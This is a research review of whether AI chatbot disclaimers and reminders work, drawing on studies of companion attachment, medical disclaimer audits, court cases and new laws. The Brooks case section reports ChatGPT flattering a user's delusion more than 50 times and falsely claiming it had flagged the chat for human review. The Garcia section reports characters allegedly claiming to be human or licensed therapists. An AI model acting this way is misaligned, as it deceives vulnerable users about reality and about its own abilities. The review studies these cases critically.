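In a survey that drew 4,076 responses, only a minority of users considered ChatGPT a friend, whether or not they were heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to see it as one and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website. The voice feature was at first available only on phones, so the most attached voice users may never have seen the survey.

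All of this is weak evidence about ChatGPT's accuracy notice. The notice warns of mistakes, so someone who treats ChatGPT as a friend is not ignoring it. People speaking aloud may not be looking at the screen. The software was also used to detect signs of emotion and did not measure whether users checked what ChatGPT told them.

### Attachment to companions that users know are artificial

Companion apps are a better test of non-human notices, because those notices are supposed to limit attachment. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,374 discussions from the main Character.AI forum on Reddit. People described using the service for company and to enter fictional worlds they loved, among other reasons. They played a part themselves while also shaping the chatbot's character. Some reported becoming attached, and some felt embarrassed.

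People who write a character's personality almost certainly know that it is artificial, so their attachment is unlikely to come from a false belief that a disclaimer could correct. Role-play also makes conversation logs hard to interpret, since a declaration of love may be part of the story. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by studying what people said about their conversations. But they collected the forum's top-ranking posts, which may describe more dramatic or amusing conversations than usual.

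In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) looked for posts by teenagers in 260 Reddit communities. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts and found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. People also described finding comfort, exploring their identity and practising for difficult social situations.

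The paper's title names three things that can make the relationship feel mutual. The chatbot responds to what the user has just said, it continues a history they seem to share, and it comes across as a particular someone. Because memory supplies the shared history, a user may experience a forgotten detail, a new model or an outage as damage to the relationship, where a search engine user would see a technical fault. A non-human notice bears only on the sense that the companion is someone. The companion still responds to the user and remembers earlier conversations.

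These posts can't show how common such feelings are, because Namvarpour and colleagues gave extra weight to posts that combined words for attachment with words for distress. They also had a model extract quotations, telling it to prioritise dependence and difficulty stopping, and they inferred age from clues such as references to school. In a check of 1,000 posts, about one in 20 of the posts that the software labelled as relevant to teenagers were not relevant, and the software missed about a quarter of the relevant posts. The study is good evidence that awareness and distress can coexist, but not that awareness has no effect.

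Forum posts contain only what people choose to tell strangers, but *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined actual conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Of the 114 conversations that were not purely role-play, 63.2% showed behaviour related to emotional overreliance. Users in these conversations expected care from the chatbot, returned to it repeatedly for support or lost confidence in their own judgement. Observable harm, such as damage to other relationships, appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

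The 63.2% figure depends heavily on how long people talked. The behaviours appeared in 9.8% of users' messages. If each message independently had a 9.8% chance of containing one, a conversation with only ten user messages would have a 64% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.902¹⁰). The figure therefore doesn't measure how many users rely on a chatbot too much. Nguyen and colleagues treat the behaviours as warning signs that need to recur or combine before anyone intervenes.

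Surveys of companion chatbot users have a similar selection problem. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports a survey of 123 Replika users. Those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The researchers recruited participants from social media groups about companion chatbots, which people who tried Replika and lost interest are unlikely to join.

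### Memory in weekly phone calls

*Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) examines CareCall, a deployed chatbot that telephones socially isolated adults in South Korea once a week for two or three minutes. After each call, the version with memory summarises what the person mentioned about their health, meals, sleep, pets and places they visit. It uses these summaries in later calls, so someone who mentioned a sore leg might be asked "How is your leg feeling?" the following week.

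The researchers compared 66 people whose chatbot had memory with 81 whose chatbot did not, using 1,252 calls from the first ten weeks. People in the memory group revealed more detail about their health. As the chatbot recalled more details, they often reacted more warmly, and they saw these conversations as personal and supportive. But some lost interest when the chatbot kept asking about a chronic illness, and some worried about privacy.

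Memory may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Jo and colleagues compared districts that had introduced different versions of the chatbot, rather than randomising people. They also dropped 27 of the 93 people in the memory group because the chatbot had never referred to a memory in their calls, and they could not apply the same filter to the other group. People who reveal little give a chatbot little to remember, so the filter probably removed some of the least talkative people from the memory group only. In an extreme case, if those 27 had revealed nothing and the other 66 had given two details per call, dropping the 27 would have raised the group's average from 1.4 to 2.0 even if memory had no effect.

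A question about a sore leg also invites a detailed answer, and the researchers counted details that people had already given in earlier calls. That made sense because a health service wants updates, but it means that more disclosure did not always involve telling the chatbot something new. In the randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory did not make a chatbot more likeable or engaging. Isolated older people may respond differently from that trial's participants, but CareCall alone is not strong evidence that they do.

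Confiding in a chatbot can sometimes be useful because it can lead to human help. Public officers monitored CareCall's recordings and contacted people who reported skipped meals, poor sleep or illness, but confiding in most chatbots does not bring such help. According to *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), several studies have found that people begin to share personal concerns with language models after building trust over time. If so, a privacy notice at sign-up would reach people before they begin sharing those concerns.

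### The decline of medical disclaimers

Developers and their models can also remove stated limits, which could in principle supply the missing comparison. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, the audit by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, reports that disclaimers fell from 26.3% of replies to 0.97%. The researchers put 500 medical questions to 17 language models, three times each. They based the questions on common internet searches about symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results.

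The audit took place in early 2025, so the years refer to when the models were released, not to what users saw at the time. The only model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included disclaimers in 80.7% of replies about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication and drug interactions, so it did not warn users consistently across topics. The averages for later years were 12.4% and 7.5%, and two of the four models from 2025 included no disclaimers.

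The paper reports a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type, and a simple average over the four models from 2025 would be about 10%. Disclaimers on images still declined, but probably by less than the paper reports.

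The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, but not advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues counted both in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). They gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 replies recommended a medical professional. Both results can be right, because a model can stop describing its own limits and still tell people to see a doctor. The questions also differed, and a model has more reason to suggest an appointment for an undiagnosed symptom than for a general question about a drug.

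Telling someone to make an appointment is more useful than "I am not a doctor", because it gives them something to do. But the models usually gave this advice even for complaints that the researchers judged suitable for self-care, so, somewhat like a notice attached to every reply, it was of limited help in telling which complaints needed a doctor. Urgent referrals were more selective. Low-urgency questions made up 34% of all questions but received only 15 of the 213 replies (7%) that told people to seek help urgently. The urgent wording would therefore be a reasonably good guide for users who learned to act on it. However, a language model did most of the rating, and it agreed only moderately with doctors on some models' replies.

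In smaller audits, the share of chatbot replies with medical disclaimers varied widely by task. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its replies about children's hip X-rays. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which concerned back pain, disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of replies to written questions but 28% of replies to questions with images.

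Frequent disclaimers are not necessarily useful warnings. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested ten invented eye emergencies and found almost no linear relationship between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful. A patient could not have used those disclaimers to spot the potentially harmful answers. With only ten cases, though, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

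No published study appears to have measured what users did as the disclaimers disappeared. The audits tested models' answers to questions without involving patients, so they can't show whether fewer people called a doctor or more people took the wrong dose. They also used developers' interfaces instead of the consumer apps, which may add their own notices.

The nearest evidence on behaviour is an experiment with older voice assistants. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) gave people medical problems for which assistants such as Siri and Alexa had previously made potentially harmful recommendations. Some replies, chosen at random, included a message not to act on the advice without first talking to a physician. The researchers then asked people what they would do. Those who heard the message were significantly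 more likely to contact a health professional, according to a summary by Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues.

This is encouraging, because the message told people exactly what to do and appeared with the advice. But stating an intention in an experiment takes less effort than making an appointment. A developer could test the effect by showing the message to a random half of users who ask about symptoms, then asking both groups a week later whether they had contacted anyone.

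### Taking support for treatment

A medical or therapeutic disclaimer is partly meant to prevent therapeutic misconception, in which users mistake a supportive chatbot for treatment. The term comes from research ethics, where it describes trial participants who mistake research procedures for care designed around their own needs. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, explain that a chatbot's simulated empathy and validation can lead users to overestimate how much psychotherapeutic support it can give and underestimate its limits. Describing a chatbot as "compassionate" or "empathetic" may add to this impression.

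Users can have this misconception while knowing that they are talking to a program. The student might think of Maya as software that treats anxiety. A notice that Maya is not human would not correct that belief, but "This is not therapy" might. Someone can also depend on a chatbot without regarding it as treatment, for example by needing its company every night.

The misconception has several parts, and a short disclaimer may correct only some of them. A therapist assesses the problem, notices when a patient gets worse and may arrange help in a crisis. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that people with mental illness may not realise that a chatbot can't provide care during a crisis. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher interviewed in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), points out that therapists also have legal duties of confidentiality that companion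 platforms lack. The student could agree that Maya isn't a therapist and still assume that somebody would respond to a message about self-harm. CareCall's users would have had some reason to assume this, because public officers monitored the calls.

There is little direct evidence on how often the misconception occurs. Of the 119 articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 32 were general conceptual works, and only two of those 32 raised it. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* reports a related problem, unrealistic expectations, in 11 of the 27 studies it reviewed. But someone can expect too much of a chatbot without thinking of it as treatment, and the number of studies doesn't show how many users had unrealistic expectations.

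Researchers could measure the misconception by asking users, for example, whether the chatbot can diagnose depression, whether anyone reads their messages and what would happen if they described an emergency. Comparing answers from people who did and did not see "not therapy" would show which beliefs the phrase corrects. The warning "Nobody monitors this chat. In an emergency, call this number" might work better because it states the consequence and offers an alternative.

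### The case against repeated reminders

Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her coauthor Campos-Castillo have made the most developed argument against laws that require companion chatbots to keep reminding people they aren't human. Their 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* is an opinion paper that draws on research about chatbot relationships, not on a new trial of reminders. They argue that users already know they are talking to a chatbot, that this knowledge can encourage them to confide in it, and that reminders can distress isolated people.

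There is good evidence that most companion users already know they are talking to an AI. It includes the Reddit posts and the trials lasting several weeks, in which researchers told participants that they were using AI and some still became more attached. Reminders may still help, just as people who know they are spending too much can spend less when an app shows them the total. The studies that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo rely on show attachment in people who know, but don't measure how attached those people would be if they were reminded every few hours. The content of the reminder also matters. New York's law requires companions to state that they can't feel human emotion, which some people doubt even when they know a chatbot is an AI.

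Part of the claim about confiding is that people open up because they expect a program not to judge them. Users say this themselves. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* analysed app reviews, including one from a user who valued being able to check in 20 times a day without overburdening friends or family. The experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk also found that people feared judgement less when they thought they were talking to an AI, though this did not clearly change what they wrote. App reviews come from people who liked or disliked a product enough to write about it, and can't show how much those reviewers would have told a human.

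The other part is that confiding deepens attachment. Campos-Castillo cites decades of research on intimacy to support this, and it is plausible for chatbots too, but the randomised evidence does not yet confirm it. In the revised analysis of the trial by Fang and colleagues, assigning people to personal conversations had no significant effect on emotional dependence. However, the trial assigned topics, and people may talk about a treasured memory without revealing much.

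The argument that reminders encourage confiding is also hard to reconcile with the argument that users already know they are talking to a chatbot. If a reminder has no effect on attachment because it tells people nothing new, it should not make them feel safer from judgement either. A reminder could affect both by bringing a known fact to mind, but then it might weaken attachment as well as encourage confiding, and only a trial could show which effect is larger. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have better support for their claim that nobody has shown reminders to work than for their prediction that reminders will increase dependence.

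Their concern about distress is based on what they call the "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a companion and feel sad that it isn't human. Laestadius told UWM, her university, that a reminder could make someone who already feels isolated feel "even more alone". The teenagers' posts about grief and guilt make this plausible, but they don't show that a reminder caused those feelings, which arose in people who already knew the companion wasn't human. The most serious predicted harm, suicidal thinking, is too rare for surveys of ordinary users to show whether reminders cause it, but its severity is a reason to test reminders cautiously before showing them to millions of people.

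The two researchers do not reject reminders altogether, but they expect them to be riskier when someone is seeking comfort for loneliness than in a less emotional exchange. They want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. A fixed timer can't adjust to the conversation. A chatbot could try to, but if it detected loneliness well enough to withhold a reminder, it could also suggest calling a friend at that moment.

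### Children and users with delusional beliefs

Lawmakers who favour reminders reason that people will depend less on a chatbot if they keep in mind that it is not human. They can also argue that users are entitled to know what they are talking to, whether or not knowing changes their behaviour. That is a strong argument for telling people clearly at the start, but a weaker one for repeating it every few hours, when the purpose is no longer to inform them.

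The case for repeating reminders is stronger for people who may not know they are talking to an AI, or may forget it. This is one reason California's rules on reminders focus on minors. A young child may understand the word "AI" and still think that a friendly character misses them. Reminders might help correct this, especially if they said in simple language that the character has no feelings. They could also interrupt a long session and prompt a child to stop, whatever their wording.

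Evidence for these benefits is missing. The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied suggest that many teenagers already know a companion chatbot is artificial and become attached anyway, but Reddit posts by 15-year-olds are weak evidence about eight-year-olds. No published trial appears to have tested repeated reminders on children. The predicted harm is also untested in this group, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to leave reminders out.

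People with delusional beliefs are another exception to the claim that users already know what disclaimers say. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, describes how someone can stop seeing a chatbot with detachment. Users underestimate how readily it agrees with them, it sounds fluent and confident whether or not it is accurate, and an emotional relationship with it makes its replies harder to judge. Someone who believes a companion chatbot is a trapped human would learn something from a notice that it isn't, if they believed the notice.

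People with delusions about a chatbot might well not believe a notice saying that it is an AI. Clinicians define delusions partly by how firmly people hold them against contrary evidence, and a user could take the notice as proof that the company was hiding the truth. Many such beliefs are also compatible with the notice, since a person who thinks that an AI has become conscious, or has chosen them for a mission, already agrees that it is an AI. Research on these cases is at an early stage. Only seven of the articles in the review by Diel and colleagues are devoted to them, and much of that work is conceptual.

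The chatbot's later replies could also undercut a reminder that it is a machine. If it kept agreeing that the user had a mission, the user would be weighing one standard sentence against a long, personal conversation. For this group, stopping the chatbot from endorsing the belief is likely to matter more than repeating the reminder.

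## Individual cases and court records

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, spent about three weeks in May 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery that threatened the world's security. According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness. He later shared his transcripts, which were more than a million words long, with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes them, making this one of the few cases in which an outsider has read the whole conversation.

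### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

The complaint in *Brooks v. OpenAI* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) alleges that OpenAI distributed ChatGPT "without a single warning to consumers". Taken literally, this is inaccurate, because ChatGPT carries a standard notice that it can make mistakes. But the notice doesn't cover flattery or the reinforcement of delusions, which are the complaint's main subjects.

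The conversation began when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. ChatGPT praised his ideas about numbers, named his theory "chronoarithmics" and later claimed that it could break the encryption that protects global payments. Brooks had doubts and asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he asked whether it was stuck in a role-play, it told him that it was not and that he was not "hallucinating this". When he mentioned that his brother suspected mania, it told him that he wasn't manic. The complaint alleges that Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times over four weeks and that ChatGPT reassured him every time.

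Brooks already had the scepticism that an accuracy notice is meant to prompt. The notice "Check important info" gives no guidance on where to check, and Brooks tried to verify what he had been reading by asking the chatbot he doubted.

As in the earlier example of the flattery banner, reassurance can mislead even someone who knows that a chatbot is often wrong, and repetition makes the effect much larger. Suppose a person gives their discovery a 1% chance of being real, and assumes the chatbot would confirm a real discovery every time and a false one half the time. Each reassurance then doubles the odds, if the person treats it as independent evidence:

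odds after n reassurances = (1/99) × 2ⁿ

After ten reassurances, the person would be about 91% sure. But if the chatbot would have reassured them regardless of the truth, the chance is still 1%.

ChatGPT's replies to Brooks were close to that extreme in at least one conversation. Adler ran more than 200 of its messages through OpenAI's own safety classifiers, programs that label text. They flagged 85.9% for unwavering agreement and 90.9% for affirming that the user was unique. The rates varied between conversations and the labels are automated, but a user can learn little about whether an idea is good from a chatbot that agrees this often.

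Brooks eventually described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance of it being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". It is unclear whether Gemini answered differently because it was a different model or because it had not taken part in the weeks of conversation. Its answer addressed his particular claim, which the accuracy notice could not do.

ChatGPT then misled him about its own abilities. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, it promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now". He asked whether this was true, and it claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't flag a conversation, request a human review, or see whether an automatic system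 has flagged a conversation.

Someone who believed these replies could have waited for help that nobody had been asked to give. Adler mentions another distressed user who thought ChatGPT was passing messages to OpenAI's executives. He advises giving the model an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. A sentence such as "I can't contact OpenAI, but you can email its support team" would also state a limit, and would be far more useful than the notice below the chat.

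Brooks emailed the support team. One early reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and another was a general message about hallucinations and approaching ChatGPT critically. According to Tech Justice Law Project, an employee later acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

The complaint also treats ChatGPT's eventual apology as a sign that the product and OpenAI knew what was happening to him. This is weak evidence, because a model that agrees with a user's theory may agree just as readily with the user's accusations.

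### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI's disclaimer was blunter than ChatGPT's. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* describes it as a small warning that everything the characters say is made up.

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and became intensely attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, and argued that the app's warning was neither reasonable nor effective.

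The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued its main ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) before any trial. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that they are. Garcia alleged that many characters, when asked, insisted they were real people and denied being chatbots. The characters also allegedly used sounds such as "Uhm", and the app displayed an ellipsis as if someone were typing. Garcia further alleged that some characters had role labels such as "Psychologist", and that Setzer had talked to one that claimed to be a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy).

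Character.AI invites people to "write your own stories" and role-play, according to a passage quoted by AEI, an American think tank. In a story, "I'm a real person" may be dialogue, which the disclaimer correctly describes as made up. But a user who sincerely wants to know whether they are talking to a person gets the same line. Because the disclaimer applies equally to everything a character says, the user can't rely on it to tell which statements are outside the story.

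The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and allowed the others to continue, including failure to warn and deceptive practices. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and was not prepared to hold at that stage that the characters' output was speech. She did not assess the on-screen disclaimer.

The failure-to-warn claim rested partly on Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. A warning might lead a parent to delete the app even if it does nothing for a teenager who is already attached. The defendants objected that Garcia had not shown that she monitored her son's use of technology or routinely read warnings, but the judge knew of no rule that required her to plead this.

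To support her deception claim, Garcia alleged that Setzer was not mature enough to understand that the character wasn't real. She did not specifically allege that he believed the therapist character held a licence. A trial might have examined what he believed. This matters because the teenagers' Reddit posts show that some young people grieve over companions they know to be artificial.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case before trial. The court dismissed it, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar lawsuits at the same time (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). No jury decided whether the disclaimer was adequate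 or whether a better one would have changed anything.

Character.AI had meanwhile changed its product. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it listed "updated prominent disclaimers", a notification about time spent and a separate model for users under 18. Because it made several changes, a later fall in harm would not show that the disclaimers caused it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the flights, applied for the refund within a week and did not get it.

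The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. Rivers found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

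Like Moffatt, most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources never opened a link. Readers can't tell from a link labelled "bereavement fares" that the page it opens contradicts the sentence around it.

The decision does not mention an accuracy notice, so it leaves open whether one would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable. Air Canada also cited terms in its contract but never supplied them, so Rivers did not rule on their effect. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court and advises companies to "warn consumers of any limitations". The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's release, so it may have had little in common with current systems.

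### Invented citations in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. They could have looked up each citation in minutes, and as lawyers they had more reason than most people to check what a chatbot told them. When the court and the opposing side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents. Like Brooks, the lawyers had relied on the chatbot to confirm its own claims.

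In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found that they had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and standing by the invented cases after the court raised the problem. He focused on their duty to check the cases, and a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would have counted against them.

The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that publicity about the case would "inoculate" other lawyers, but he later called this naive (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The publicity was a much stronger warning than ChatGPT's notice because it named the exact error and showed the penalty. Damien Charlotin's database nevertheless grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, 2025, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations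 in legal filings*).

Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these cases involve people representing themselves, not lawyers. The database mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, though Charlotin has added a few in which AI use was only alleged. It does not include errors that nobody noticed.

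The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The counts for recent quarters could still rise if he finds more decisions from them. He attributes the decline mostly to better models, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

Neither the rise nor the fall measures how well warnings work. If ten times as many people used AI for legal work and each was half as likely to file an invented citation, the number of cases would increase fivefold. The output of specialist products also needs checking. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites research in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

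### When the replies contradict the warning

In these cases, people saw a general disclaimer or could have found correct information, and the system then gave them more specific answers. ChatGPT displayed a notice that it could make mistakes, but its replies assured Brooks that his discovery was not a mistake. Character.AI's characters allegedly claimed to be real despite a disclaimer that everything they said was made up. ChatGPT gave the lawyers in *Mata* case names, quotations and finally whole judgments. The Air Canada case fits this pattern less well because the record contains no warning, only a correct web page that the chatbot's answer contradicted.

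The contradiction between the disclaimers and the chatbots' replies was most damaging when people asked about it directly. Brooks wanted to know whether the discovery was real, and users of Character.AI allegedly asked whether they were talking to a person. Someone who asks such a question has noticed a possible problem and is paying attention, which a footer rarely achieves. Answering "I can't confirm this, so show it to a mathematician" or "I'm an AI" would have told users the chatbot's limits when they wanted to know them, whereas the false answer eased their doubts.

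Blanchard and colleagues draw a related lesson from *Moffatt* and the penalties for lawyers. In their reading, responsibility depends on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, not only on whether someone disclosed that it could be wrong.

### Selection and legal standards

These cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often notices work or how often chatbots cause delusions. A user who read the notice, showed the theory to a mathematician on the first day and dropped it would have no reason to sue, and a lawyer who deleted an invented citation before filing would not appear in Charlotin's database. Much of the detail about Brooks and Setzer also comes from legal complaints, which give one side's account.

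Courts and psychologists also evaluate warnings differently. Under the Florida law applied in *Garcia*, a plaintiff's failure to read a warning label defeats a claim that the warning was inadequate, whereas a psychologist would say that a label nobody reads has failed at the first stage. Conversely, a company may be liable for omitting a warning that most users would have ignored, if the plaintiff can show that they personally would have acted on it.

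The cases are more useful for suggesting what to test. None of the earlier experiments varied whether a chatbot upheld or contradicted its own notice when a user asked about it. Researchers could show everyone the same accuracy notice, plant some wrong answers, and have the chatbot respond to "Are you sure?" by reassuring one group and suggesting where to check to the other. Comparing how often each group kept the wrong answers would show how much the notice's effect depends on the chatbot's later replies.

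## What laws and developers' specifications require, and how the evidence bears on them

Several governments now require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. The newest laws also restrict how a chatbot may behave afterwards, at least with children.

### Reminders in California and New York

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires an operator to display a clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is under 18, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI. It must also remind the user, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, while adults in California have no right to repeated reminders.

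SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide, will replace California's rules for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start six months later. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the three-hour reminder. From 1 July 2027, a companion chatbot that accepts children must instead repeat "periodically during extended interactions" that it is an AI, in language suited to a child. Unless another law requires one, California will have no reminder for minors in the first half of 2027.

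New York's law covers adults too. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to state, aloud or in writing, that the user is not communicating with a human, but it doesn't prescribe the wording. It also doesn't require a statement that the companion can't feel emotion, although some accounts say it does.

The table compares these duties with the European Union's, which the next part describes.

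| Law | Who must be told | When | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Anyone who could reasonably be misled, and all known minors | For known minors, at least every three hours | Since January 2026; the part on minors ends on 1 January 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | Children, and adults if the operator does not determine users' ages | Periodically in long conversations | From 1 July 2027 |
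| New York, Article 47 | All users of AI companions | At the start, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours | Since November 2025 |
| European Union, Article 50 | Anyone to whom it is not obvious | By the first interaction | Since August 2026 |

Many people who become attached to a chatbot would never see a three-hour reminder. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had short daily conversations, so under New York's rule they would have seen about 20 opening notices and no three-hour reminders. No published trial appears to have compared the three-hour interval with any other. The interval will soon be irrelevant for children in California, because Adam's Law limits a single session to one hour unless a parent changes the setting.

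### Who counts as a user in need of a notice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to far more than companions. According to the law firm CMS, providers must tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Another firm, Stephenson Harwood, says this information must be clear, distinguishable and accessible. Article 50 does not require later reminders, an accuracy notice or a scope disclaimer. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) appeared less than two weeks before the duties began to apply.

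Under both SB 243 and Article 50, the need for a notice depends on what a sensible person would think, which spares most users a notice they don't need. But these tests don't describe the users who would learn the most from being told a chatbot isn't human, such as young children and people with delusions about a chatbot. New York's newest law instead tests for deception by its effect on minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones.

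Role labels also affect which laws apply. New York's Article 47 covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company therefore has a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to call its chatbot an assistant. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so one that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship may be covered whatever it is called. Eichen and Leong expect the law to include some general-purpose chatbots.

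### Laws about what a chatbot does

From July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing 14 things with a child. These include claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, claiming a special understanding of the child, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and using praise out of proportion to the context. The chatbot also must not try to diagnose or treat a child's health unless it is a regulated medical device. Memory of earlier conversations must be off by default, and only a parent can turn it on.

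New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not provide to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it experiences human emotions, imply a personal or professional relationship, flatter the user, or present anything as its personal opinion. It also may not draw on personal matters or health information that the user revealed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The existing duty to give reminders stays in place.

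The new law covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation. A chatbot sold as a productivity tool is no longer exempt if it can talk about other subjects. If the student who uses Maya were 17 and lived in New York, the heading "your statistics tutor" might count as implying a professional relationship, and Maya's question about last week's mock exam might count as using a personal matter from an earlier session. Most people would not associate either feature with an unsafe companion.

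The experiments on flattery strongly support the rules against it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to restrictions on claimed emotions, but little to restrictions on memory. All of these results come from adults, and legislators may reasonably be more cautious with children than the average results suggest.

The two states also treat memory of a crisis differently. California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe, so a chatbot could take account of an earlier mention of self-harm. New York's text has no such exception and, read literally, would require a chatbot to ignore that a teenager described suicidal thoughts last week.

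### Chatbots presented as professionals

Other laws deal with chatbots that claim to be professionals, as one allegedly did with Sewell Setzer. The law firm Dechert identifies such laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee. Nevada bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental or behavioural health care. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals and bars them from letting an AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. A "not therapy" disclaimer in small print would probably not exempt a company that offered AI therapy in Illinois.

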